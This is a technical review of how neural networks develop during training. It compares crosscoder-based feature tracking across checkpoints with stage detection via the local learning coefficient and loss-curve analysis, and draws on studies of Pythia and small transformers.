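# Combining feature tracking across training checkpoints with loss-landscape detection of developmental stages

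## What stage detection and feature tracking each measure

Stage detection and feature tracking are two ways of studying how a neural network changes during training. Stage detection finds the training steps at which one stage ends and the next begins, usually by measuring how the network's error responds to small changes in its weights. Feature tracking records when the network's internal representations of input properties, such as "this text is in French", appear, strengthen or fade. Researchers have applied both to language models.

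### Training, checkpoints and the loss landscape

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its weights, a large collection of numbers that start out random. At each training step, the training program runs the model on a batch of text and computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave the actual next tokens a low probability. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A run takes many thousands of steps, and at chosen points the researchers save a copy of all the weights, called a checkpoint (or "snapshot" in some papers). Pythia, an open suite of language models, comes with 154 public checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses 32 of them, from step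 0 to step 143,000. Stage detection and feature tracking both work from checkpoints, so a change that begins and ends between two checkpoints shows up only as a difference between them.

Suppose a model has just two weights. Each pair of values is a point on a flat map, and the loss at that point is the height of the ground there. This surface is the loss landscape, and training is a mostly downhill walk across it. Its low points can have different shapes, as three examples from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrate. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the lowest point is the bottom of a round bowl, and moving both weights away from it by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.02. If the loss is w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, there is still a single lowest point, but the ground around it is so flat that the same move raises the loss by only 0.0002.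 If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴, it is zero along both axes, so either weight can take any value without raising the loss, as long as the other stays at zero.

Degeneracy is the extent to which weights can change near a given point without changing the loss, and it increases from the first surface to the third. The local learning coefficient (LLC), which comes from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory, measures degeneracy, and a lower LLC means more degeneracy. We need a measure like this for real models because we can't see their loss landscapes directly. The small language model that Hoogland and colleagues trained has about 3 million weights, and a random two-dimensional slice through its loss landscape will almost certainly look like an ordinary bowl and not show the degenerate directions.

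The LLC, which measures degeneracy, should rise during training when a model comes to rely on a new internal structure, because weights that were free to vary presumably become constrained. It should fall when the model drops or simplifies a structure. Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC at checkpoints throughout their run and placed a stage boundary wherever the curve briefly levelled off, which gave five stages. Their companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, notes that many such stages leave no visible mark on the loss curve. It also describes essential dynamics, a second way of finding boundaries, based on how the model's outputs on a fixed set of inputs move during training. Both methods show when stages begin and end, but to find out what happened within a stage, Hoogland and colleagues had to devise separate tests for particular abilities and structures they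 already suspected.

### Features and superposition

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, the activations. A list of 768 numbers is a point in a 768-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space that corresponds to a recognisable property of the input. Some well-known support for this idea comes from systems that represent words as lists of numbers. In many of them, subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Features are harder to define exactly. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and had reservations about all of them. They chose to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron.

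A neural network can represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. A 768-dimensional space has at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than 768 features there can't make all their directions perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in very small networks. They trained a network to store five features in two dimensions and varied how often each feature was present. When the features were present nearly all the time, the network stored only the two most important, in perpendicular directions. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

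Superposition causes interference between features. Neighbouring arrows in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active with strength 1, a reading along the neighbouring arrow gives about 0.31 even though the neighbouring feature is absent. The trained networks had a slight negative offset that cut off small false readings like this one, and superposition works well as long as few features are active at once. Larger spaces can hold far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Superposition is also a common explanation for why single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things. Because they do, tracking a model's development neuron by neuron is a poor strategy.

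### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network trained to undo superposition. It rewrites a model's activations at one layer as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, which often has many times more entries than the layer has dimensions. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the use of many entries at once. A researcher then labels each entry by reading the passages on which it is most active. The entries are only estimates of the network's features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that SAEs whose directions hardly move from their random starting positions score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE can also split one feature of the network into several entries.

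Features are hard to track through training with SAEs because SAEs trained on different checkpoints learn unrelated dictionaries. Entry 512 in one has nothing to do with entry 512 in another. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) shows this problem in the smaller Pythia-160M model, in a study of the unembedding, the final matrix that turns activations into scores for each token. SAEs trained separately on 32 checkpoints gave a common index of features only when the descriptions were allowed to be much less sparse, and a single SAE trained on the last checkpoint failed on the early ones.

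A crosscoder solves this with one shared set of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2024) introduced the method to compare layers of one model and then to compare different models. Ge and colleagues adapted it to checkpoints. The crosscoder takes the activations of all the checkpoints together and computes which features are active on a given token. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, a set of directions used to rebuild that checkpoint's activations from the shared features. Two checkpoints therefore have a feature in common if it is active on the same text in both, even if its direction has changed. This matters because Ge and colleagues found that most features turn almost perpendicular to their earlier direction around step 1,000.

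The crosscoder's training also penalises long decoder vectors, which pushes a feature's vector close to zero length at any checkpoint where the feature does nothing useful. The length, or decoder norm, thus indicates how strongly the feature is present at each checkpoint, and plotting it against training steps shows roughly when the feature forms and how it changes. Lindsey and colleagues called their comparison of models very preliminary and reported many features they did not understand. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, later found that features exclusive to one of the compared models tend to be active on too much text, and text that is too varied, to interpret easily. If the same holds between checkpoints, the newly formed features, which are of most interest here, would be the hardest to label.

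### Attention heads, previous-token heads and induction heads

The induction head is the best-studied example of a structure that forms at an identifiable time. Most current language models are transformers, networks that pass information between tokens through components called attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, and copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current token's position. A previous-token head puts nearly all its weight on the token immediately before.

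An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", with each word treated as one token, a previous-token head in an early layer adds the information that "cat" came just before to the activations at "sat". At the second "cat", an induction head in a later layer uses this information to give most of its attention to "sat", and raises the probability of "sat" as the next token. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorized phrases don't help. Models with a single layer do not form induction heads because the induction head depends on the output of a previous-token head in an earlier layer.

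Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with dozens of checkpoints for each kind of model. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed early in training, at the same point that the loss curve showed a bump and in-context learning improved sharply. In-context learning is the ability to use earlier text to predict later tokens better. In small attention-only models, removing the heads greatly reduced in-context learning, which is strong causal evidence that they produce it. For large models, the evidence was mostly correlational.

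Such a change may involve very few directions in weight space. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a minimal task in a modified transformer and proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the weights. In their experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head. The time the head took to emerge grew roughly with the square of the context length.

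An attention head is a component of the model, whereas a feature is a direction in the activations that the model's components produce. Ge and colleagues searched a crosscoder for two kinds of feature. Previous-token features depend on the preceding token, while induction features are active on a token that has appeared before and help predict what came after it. In Pythia-6.9B, the previous-token features emerged first, around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and the induction features emerged mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. This order is consistent with induction heads depending on previous-token heads, but the induction features emerged over too long a period to look much like a single sudden event.

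### Whether the two measurements agree

The suspicion that features and the loss landscape change together goes back to the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. In one run, they plotted the fraction of a dimension that each feature occupied. For some features this fraction jumped, and the loss dropped with each jump, very slightly at the first and more at a later one. They suspected that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps. If that is right, a stage boundary found in the landscape should have a burst of feature formation near it. A burst is an interval in which features form faster than a stated baseline predicts.

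Stage detection and feature tracking measure different things. The local learning coefficient (LLC), used to detect stages, is a property of all the weights at once, relative to the average loss on some body of text, and has one value per checkpoint. A crosscoder of the kind Ge and colleagues used to track features is trained on the activations of one layer and produces thousands of curves, one per feature. Either measurement could therefore change a lot while the other barely changed.

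In the simplest case, stage boundaries coincide with bursts of new features. Loss-landscape detection then identifies when the change occurred, and the features that formed around that time suggest what changed. The timing alone would not show that the new features caused the change in the landscape.

A stage boundary could also occur without a burst of new features. Hoogland and colleagues trained a second, smaller transformer on linear regression problems, and in two of its stages the LLC fell while many weights in its normalisation layers, which rescale activations, went to zero. A simplification like this could produce a clear boundary without adding any feature. The LLC also fell during one stage of the language model's training, for reasons they could not explain. If no burst appears at a boundary, the crosscoder might also have missed it, since a crosscoder trained on a middle layer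 will miss features that form elsewhere.

The remaining possibility is that many features form in a burst without a detected stage boundary. For example, a few hundred features for rare kinds of text could form within a short interval and change the average loss too little to register. This would fit Hoogland and colleagues' expectation that only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, affect degeneracy enough to stand out as separate stages. A single run could show all three patterns at different points, so each boundary and each burst has to be examined separately.

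Most of the evidence comes from studies that used only one of the two methods, and no published study appears to have used both on the same language model. Hoogland and colleagues interpreted their stages by testing for n-gram statistics and particular attention heads, and did not use a sparse dictionary. Ge and colleagues mention singular learning theory as a complementary framework, but they base their account of training on decoder norms, the loss and simple word statistics. Hoogland and colleagues studied a two-layer attention-only network with 3 million weights, while Ge and colleagues studied full transformers with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights, so a stage boundary at step 8,500 in the small network has no obvious counterpart among the larger models' checkpoints.

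## Finding stage boundaries with the local learning coefficient

Dividing a training run into stages with the local learning coefficient (LLC) requires reliable estimates and a rule for deciding where the LLC curve has levelled off. Both involve choices that can shift the stage boundaries. The estimates also go beyond the theory, which defines the LLC only at a minimum of the loss.

### The LLC as a rate of shrinkage

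As the loss threshold falls, the region below it shrinks more slowly on a more degenerate surface. On the round bowl with loss w₁² + w₂², the points with loss below a threshold ε form a disc with area πε, so halving ε halves the area. On the flatter surface w₁⁴ + w₂⁴, the area is proportional to the square root of ε, and halving ε leaves about 71% of it. On w₁²w₂⁴, the low points form a cross along the two axes. Near the centre, the area is roughly proportional to the fourth root of ε once ε is small, so halving ε leaves about 84%.

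The LLC is the exponent in this relation, so it equals 1, 1/2 and 1/4 for the three surfaces. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it for a local minimum w* of the population loss, which is the average loss over everything the data source could produce. Let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in a small ball around w* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w*. As ε approaches zero,

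V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1)

where λ is the LLC, c is a constant and m is a whole number, the multiplicity. In the three examples m is 1, so the logarithmic factor drops out. The LLC also has a meaning in bits: once the tolerated error is small, halving it takes λ more bits to specify the weights precisely enough. Smoothly relabelling the weights doesn't change the LLC, so it doesn't depend on superficial differences in how a model is written down. The size of the ball can matter. Enlarging it can never raise the LLC, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, because the value for a region is the smallest value at any point inside it.

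When the loss near a minimum is a sum of separate terms, one for each weight, the LLC is the sum of the weights' contributions. A weight that enters as a square contributes 1/2, a weight that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4, and a weight the loss doesn't depend on contributes 0. A term's coefficient makes no difference, so 5w² and 500w² both contribute 1/2. If all d weights enter as squares, the LLC has its maximum value of d/2, which would be about 1.68 million for the two-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues. The rule doesn't apply to a product such as w₁²w₂⁴, where the LLC is the smaller of the two factors' values, 1/4.

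Very different surfaces can have the same LLC. With three weights, w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ both have an LLC of 1, although only the second depends on all three weights. Partly for this reason, the LLC of a whole model can't identify the structure that formed, and researchers also compute a refined LLC for separate parts of a model.

### Free energy and sudden switches

The reason to expect stages in the LLC comes from Bayesian statistics. Suppose that, instead of training one model, we assign a probability to every possible setting of the weights and update these probabilities on n samples of data. The updated probabilities form the posterior. The statistician Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed how the posterior divides itself between regions of weight space. The total probability of a region is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy,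 and

F ≈ n · L + λ · log n

Here L is the loss at the region's lowest point, λ is the LLC there, and log is the natural logarithm. The approximation omits smaller terms, of order log log n. Low loss and high degeneracy both lower the free energy, but the loss term grows much faster with n.

Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A and an LLC 5 higher. With n samples, B has an advantage of 0.01n from its loss and a penalty of 5 log n from its LLC. At 1,000 samples, the advantage is 10 and the penalty about 35, so nearly all the posterior probability is in A. The two are equal near 4,170 samples. Ignoring smaller terms, A is still about four times as probable as B at 4,000 samples, but B is about eight times as probable as A at 4,400. A steady increase in data thus produces an abrupt switch, with a drop in the loss and a jump in the LLC. Between switches, the posterior stays in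 one region and the LLC stays constant. By analogy with these periods, Hoogland and colleagues use plateaus in the LLC as stage boundaries.

Ordinary training follows a single set of weights downhill and keeps no posterior, so the analogy needs separate evidence. Hoogland and colleagues rely mainly on earlier work by Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, in which both Bayesian inference and ordinary training switched rapidly between solutions, with sudden changes in the estimated LLC. The analogy also explains only part of what Hoogland and colleagues observed. The LLC rises at the switch in the example above, but it sometimes fell in their experiments. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but an ideal Bayesian posterior would have favoured the more degenerate region from the start. They call a full theoretical account of these stages an open problem.

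### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure volumes directly in a space with millions of dimensions, so Lau and colleagues start from the free energy formula instead. Rearranged, it gives λ ≈ (F − nL)/log n. They then replace F with something easier to compute, the average of n times the loss over weights drawn at random from a version of the posterior that stays close to w*. The draws use an inverse temperature β = 1/log n, because at that value the average has the same leading terms as F. The estimator that results is

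estimated λ = nβ · (average loss of the sampled weights − loss at w*)

In practice, a program starts at a checkpoint's weights, samples nearby weights and records how much the loss rises. If the landscape is very degenerate, many nearby weights have nearly the same loss, so the estimate is low. The formula agrees with the counting rule. For a single weight that enters the loss as a square, random sampling at inverse temperature β raises the loss by 1/(2nβ) on average, which the formula multiplies by nβ to give a contribution of 1/2. By the same calculation, a weight that enters as a fourth power contributes 1/4.

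The wandering program is stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). At every step, it changes the weights by

(η/2) · [−nβ · (gradient of the loss on a small batch) + γ · (w* − w)] + random noise of variance η

The gradient term pulls the weights towards lower loss, and the noise keeps them moving. The term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls them back towards the checkpoint so that they don't drift to another part of the landscape. The step size η sets how far the weights move in each step. An SGLD step takes about as much compute as an ordinary training step. Researchers run several independent sequences of steps, called chains, and average the results. They often discard the first part of each chain, the burn-in, because the chain is still settling.

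### Calibration and failed chains

Poorly chosen SGLD settings can produce meaningless estimates. As rules of thumb, Hoogland and colleagues recommend a step size large enough for the estimate to settle within each chain, but small enough to avoid numerical trouble. Within that limit, γ should be as small as possible, to let the chains explore, and β should be as large as possible, up to 1/log n. They swept a grid of settings on the final checkpoints and then tested the chosen values on earlier ones, which is necessary because settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier.

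They also plotted a trace for each chain, which is the running estimate against the number of steps taken, and found three ways in which chains fail:

- When the gradient term is too large, the chain becomes numerically unstable and the estimate explodes.
- When the step size is too small, the trace is still climbing when the chain ends, so the estimate depends on where the chain happened to stop.
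- When the localisation is too weak, the chain escapes to a better optimum, where the loss is lower than at the checkpoint. The estimate can then turn negative, which a true LLC never is.

For the two-layer language model, they ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, with batches of 100 sequences, a step size of 0.001 and a γ of 100 (a summary table in the same paper lists 200). They reset the random seed before each checkpoint so that every checkpoint received the same batches and the same noise, which smoothed the LLC curve without changing its overall shape. Estimating the LLC at all checkpoints took around 200 hours on one A100 GPU, whereas training the model took about 6. This is because, at 500 checkpoints (one for every 100 training steps), the chains would take 2 million steps in total, 40 times as many as the training run. For repeat runs with fewer chains, estimation took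 about 2 hours on a TPU, Google's chip for machine learning.

The settings also affect what the estimate means. Hoogland and colleagues set nβ to m/log m, where m is the batch size, which gives about 21.7. With 5 million training samples, the default would have been about 324,000. They argue that the default forces tiny steps, in which the gradient overwhelms the noise and the chains explore poorly. With the smaller value, the chains move much further from the checkpoint. Over the whole run, the estimated LLC rose by about 58. Dividing by 21.7 shows that the gap between the average loss of the sampled weights and the checkpoint's own loss widened by about 2.7, while the run lowered the loss by only about 4.5. The sampled weights must have been far worse language models than the later checkpoints, whereas the LLC is defined for a vanishingly small rise in loss.

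Localisation also biases the estimate. With these settings, a weight w that raises the loss by 2.3w² contributes only 1/4, half of what the counting rule gives, because the pull towards the checkpoint limits how far the weight moves. Weights with gentler slopes contribute even less. The estimates are therefore most informative when researchers compare them within one series with fixed settings. Values from different studies may not be comparable. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used a γ of 0.01 for small transformers trained on regression problems, while the γ that Hoogland and colleagues used for a similar model works out to about 67.

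### From the curve to the boundaries

Once they have an LLC estimate for each checkpoint, Hoogland and colleagues find the boundaries in four steps:

1. They fit a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model of a curve, to the estimates. This smooths out the noise.
2. They compute the slope of the smoothed curve against the logarithm of the training step. The logarithm compensates for the fact that the LLC, like the loss, changes more slowly as training goes on.
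3. They mark the checkpoints where the slope is zero. At a peak or a trough, the slope changes sign, so the boundary is easy to locate.
4. Sometimes the curve flattens and then continues in the same direction, and the slope may never quite reach zero. There, they mark the point where the slope is smallest, provided that it falls below a set tolerance.

The result depends on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the slope is measured against the step or its logarithm, and the tolerance. Choosing these settings takes judgment, but the procedure needs none after that. The tolerance matters most for the boundaries that are hardest to see. In the language model, the boundary at step 900 is a flattening between two long rises in the LLC, so detecting it depends on the tolerance. The boundaries at steps 6,500 and 8,500 are a peak and a trough, which are easier to locate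 but involve a much smaller change in the LLC.

### Stages of the language model

Hoogland and colleagues trained their two-layer attention-only language model for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of English text. The procedure gave boundaries at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000.

| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What formed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
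| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Predictions from the current token alone |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Use of position; common short phrases |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Previous-token heads |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction heads; in-context learning |
| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | No significant change found |

To identify what formed in LM1, Hoogland and colleagues compared the model's predictions with bigram statistics, which record how often each token follows each other token. The predictions matched these statistics most closely around step 900, when their score was only 0.3 above the best achievable value. For LM2, they set the model's position information to zero and measured the loss again. Before step 900 this made almost no difference, but afterwards the two losses diverged. In the same stage, the model got much better at completing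 common sequences of three and four tokens.

During stages LM3 and LM4, two first-layer heads increasingly attended to the previous token. Two second-layer heads then became induction heads in LM4. The effect is visible in a Harry Potter passage, where the model's predictions for the later tokens of "Dursley" improved after the name had appeared once.

The evidence for the induction heads also shows that a process can begin before the stage boundary that marks it. Near the start of LM2, the future induction heads were already reading from the parts of the activations that first-layer heads wrote to, thousands of steps before their attention patterns changed. The LLC curve has no boundary for this early change other than the one at step 900. If features behave similarly, some of those involved in a stage could form well before the stage begins.

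LM3 is the least certain stage. The LLC falls by only 1.57, far less than it rises in the stages on either side, and Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that this may have to do with interaction between heads. However, when they repeated the training with five seeds, which changed the initial weights and the order of the batches, stages LM1 to LM4 appeared every time. LM5 varied more, and the procedure divided it further in three of the five runs. They draw no conclusions from those extra stages because the estimates are noisy late in training.

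They also trained a one-layer model, which underwent the LM1-to-LM2 change at the same checkpoint, step 900, when its predictions came closest to bigram statistics and position information began to matter. But its estimated LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, so step 900 was the second boundary in its curve instead of the first. They didn't investigate the fall closely. Stages of two models therefore can't safely be matched by number, because the same development can occur at a different boundary in each. They also suspect that the first plateau was clearer because they used a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens, which makes individual pairs of tokens more common.

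### Stages of the regression model

The regression model had only 51,717 weights. Each input contained up to eight examples of a linear relationship, each consisting of four numbers and a noisy result that the model had to predict. The relationship changed between inputs, so the model could do well only by working it out from earlier examples in the same input. Hoogland and colleagues trained the model for 500,000 steps and estimated the LLC at 190 checkpoints.

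| Stage | Steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | Predictions near zero, ignoring the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | In-context learning |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | Worse on unusually large inputs; normalisation weights fall to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, spreading to earlier layers |
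| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | No significant change found |

Since the average relationship is zero, a model that ignores the examples does best by predicting zero. LR1 therefore resembles LM1, in which the language model predicted as well as it could from the current token alone. All five seeds gave the same five stages, with very little variation.

LR3 and LR4 are the clearest examples of a falling LLC. Together they lowered the loss by only 0.12, while the LLC dropped by 56.4. When a normalisation weight becomes zero, later weights that multiply its output no longer affect the result, so under the counting rule each contributes 0 to the LLC instead of up to 1/2. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the drop, but can't say whether it explains all of it. The argument also strictly requires the normalisation weights to be exactly zero, and in some layers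 they were only small.

In the same model, the LLC was also compared with an older way of measuring flatness that uses the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives of the loss. The Hessian's largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace adds up the curvature in all directions. Both rose along with the LLC at first. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC kept rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC fell. The Hessian measures revealed only one of the four stage boundaries.

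One reason the Hessian measures found fewer boundaries than the LLC is that a few steep directions dominate them, while the LLC also depends on the many nearly flat ones. Another is that second derivatives can't distinguish a weight that enters the loss as a fourth power from one that has no effect, since both have zero curvature at the minimum. The comparison favours the LLC, but it covers one small model and two summaries of the Hessian. This model's loss curve alone clearly shows two of the four boundaries, while the Hessian measures found one. A language model would be a fairer test because the boundaries are much less visible in its loss, but Hoogland and colleagues didn't make the Hessian comparison there.

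### What the newest version claims

Hoogland and colleagues have made their claims more cautious over successive versions of their paper. The first, *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024), introduced two methods of detecting stage boundaries, one based on the model's weights and the other on its outputs. The title of a later version stated that degeneracy "drives" development. The 2025 version, *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, divides training by the LLC alone. It describes the evidence for a link between degeneracy and structure as suggestive, and leaves to future work whether changes in either cause changes in the other. The scores also tracked abilities that Olsson and colleagues and others had already described, so the match between stages and abilities is little evidence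 about abilities that nobody thought to measure.

### Estimates away from a minimum

The main theoretical objection to the method is that the LLC is defined only at a local minimum, while nearly every checkpoint comes from a model that is still improving. Moving in some directions from such a checkpoint lowers the loss, so the checkpoint doesn't have the lowest loss in any ball around it, and the volume V(ε) no longer has its intended meaning.

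The estimator still returns a number, but that number depends on the slope of the loss. Suppose the loss falls steadily in one direction with slope g. The sampler drifts downhill until the localisation stops it, which lowers the estimate by (nβ)²g²/γ. With an nβ of 21.7 and a γ of 100, that is about 4.7g², so a slope of 0.6 would lower the estimate by 1.7, slightly more than the entire dip in LM3. This case is simplified, because a real landscape also curves, but it shows that a change in how steeply the loss is falling could look like a change in degeneracy. Researchers could check for this by recording the gradient norm along with the LLC at each checkpoint.

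Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge the problem and respond mostly with practical evidence. Lau and colleagues found that the estimator, applied to trained weights, accurately recovers the LLC of a nearby minimum, and Chen and colleagues obtained reliable estimates throughout training. In Hoogland and colleagues' own runs, the estimates were stable as long as the localisation was strong enough. They also speculate that the procedure may in effect measure the LLC of a different landscape in which the current weights are at a critical point, where the slope is zero.

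Stable estimates ease concerns about noise but give little evidence of what the number measures, and strengthening the localisation to obtain them also increases the bias described above. The idea that the estimates describe another landscape is more promising, though so far it is only a conjecture. A theorem in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) gives it some mathematical support. It compares two SGLD chains that start at the same weights and receive the same noise, one using the real data and the other a modified version. If the gradients barely differ between the two datasets in the region around the checkpoint, the chains stay close with high probability. An LLC estimate might therefore describe a simplified version of the data that leaves out patterns the model can't yet respond to. If a checkpoint is near a minimum for that simplified data, its estimate would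 be meaningful even though the model is still learning from the real data. The theorem doesn't show that this holds for the checkpoints of any particular run.

Another option is to change what the sampler measures. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025), which calls the localising term ad hoc, proposes a related measure of local volume that can use the KL divergence, the amount by which a model's output probabilities differ from those of the checkpoint. This difference is zero at the checkpoint and can't be negative, so every checkpoint is a minimum. However, the resulting measure shows how far the weights can move without changing the model's behaviour, and it counts even changes that would improve the model's predictions.

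Training also breaks the theory's assumption that the loss comes from independent samples. A language model learns to predict every token in a sequence, so its loss includes many overlapping stretches of the same text. Hoogland and colleagues compared their estimates on the regression model with a version that uses independent samples. Both versions ranked the checkpoints in the same order, and their values were close except at the final checkpoint. This objection seems much less serious than the one about minima.

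### Reliability and larger models

Work on the estimator since then has mostly concerned the sampler. *From Global to Local* (2025) tests samplers on deep linear networks, which are chains of matrix multiplications, with up to about 100 million weights. Unlike those of most neural networks, their exact LLCs are known, so the estimates can be checked. Samplers that adapt the step size for each weight, such as RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD, gave better estimates than plain SGLD, the method used to find the stage boundaries above. It would be worth repeating the language-model analysis with one of them to see whether the boundaries depend partly on the sampler.

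Chain length is another concern. According to *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, SGLD estimators need many epochs, or passes through the dataset, to settle. Each language-model chain used 20,000 of the 5 million training sequences. Traces that flatten within 200 steps suggest that the chains had settled near the checkpoint, but a chain can look settled before it has explored the slower directions. The regression chains were much longer, at 5,000 steps each, with the first 1,000 discarded. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* used 4,000 steps and discarded 2,500 after inspecting loss traces, which took about one TPU hour for each training run. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025), which studies models that suddenly begin to generalise, also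 had to tune the settings before SGLD was numerically stable.

The estimator scales reasonably well. Lau and colleagues applied it to deep linear networks with 100 million weights, to image classifiers and to transformer language models. In ResNet18, an image classifier, they found that a higher learning rate, smaller batches or more momentum led to a lower LLC and better accuracy on new images, even though the training loss fell to nearly zero in most cases. The LLC thus differed between models that the training loss didn't distinguish. Hoogland and colleagues report that the computation needed for the estimate grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, whereas for the full Hessian it grows with the square of that number.

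These results concern estimates of the LLC. Finding stage boundaries is harder because it requires many estimates that are precise enough to reveal a brief plateau. The largest model to which Hoogland and colleagues applied the boundary procedure has 3.36 million weights. Running their language-model settings on all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would take 616,000 sampling steps, over four times as many steps as its training run. Even then, the curve would have fewer than a third as many points as in the analysis of the small model, and a short stage like LM3 could easily be missed.

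## Finding stage boundaries from the loss curve and from essential dynamics

Training programs already record the loss, so looking for stage boundaries in the loss curve takes no extra computation. Essential dynamics, which follows a model's outputs on fixed inputs during training, takes one pass over those inputs per checkpoint. Both methods use far less compute than an LLC estimate, which takes thousands of sampling steps. However, a language model's loss curve can be smooth across several stages, and essential dynamics can produce turning points from pure noise.

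### Plateaus and drops

A loss curve can flatten when training passes close to a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but the loss decreases in some directions. The smallest deep linear network, which multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b, has such a point. If the correct output equals the input, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². The slope along a is proportional to b, and the slope along b is proportional to a. Both slopes are zero when both weights are zero, although the loss there is 0.5 and its minimum is 0.

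Suppose both weights start at 0.01 and move downhill at a speed equal to the slope. The product ab starts at 0.0001 and at first grows roughly in proportion to its own size, so it starts slowly. It takes about 3.5 units of time to reach 0.1, then 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Starting both weights at 0.001 would make the plateau 2.3 units longer, but the drop would take the same time.

A network with several such pairs of weights can move from saddle to saddle. If one pair must reach a product of 3 and another a product of 1, the first reaches half its target at about time 1.7 and the second at about 4.6. The total loss starts at 5, drops to about 0.5, stays there for a while and then drops to 0. In larger deep linear networks, each pair corresponds to a pattern in the data, and the network learns the strongest patterns first. *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* notes that such clean steps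 depend on suitable starting weights and on patterns with well-separated strengths.

Language models don't seem to learn this way. Their loss doesn't go through a series of plateaus, and its slope never comes close to zero. Hoogland and colleagues' working hypothesis is that parts of the model are at saddles or minima for parts of the data. The average loss over all the data would then show little sign of these saddles and minima.

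### Why many drops can look smooth

Suppose a model learns 100 skills, each responsible for 1% of the total fall in loss. Each skill takes 400 steps to learn, and the model starts on a new one every 100 steps. The model is then learning about four skills at any time, and every 100 steps bring about 1% of the total fall. The loss curve is nearly a straight line, even though each skill produces a fairly sudden drop.

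In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that a smooth loss curve hides abrupt transitions during much of language-model training. They cite work by Saxe and colleagues showing that a sum of many abrupt transitions can be smooth. Some skills also build on others, so the model can't learn them all at once. Looking at the loss on single tokens helps only partly, because predicting one token may take several skills learned at different times.

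### When the loss curve is enough

The loss curve of Hoogland and colleagues' regression model clearly shows the stage boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but not those at 126,000 and 320,000. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, the loss fell by about 0.42 each time the number of steps doubled. In each of the three later stages, it fell by only about 0.04 per doubling. The rate of decrease therefore dropped about tenfold at step 40,000 but barely changed at the two later boundaries, although the LLC fell by 56 in the stages they end.

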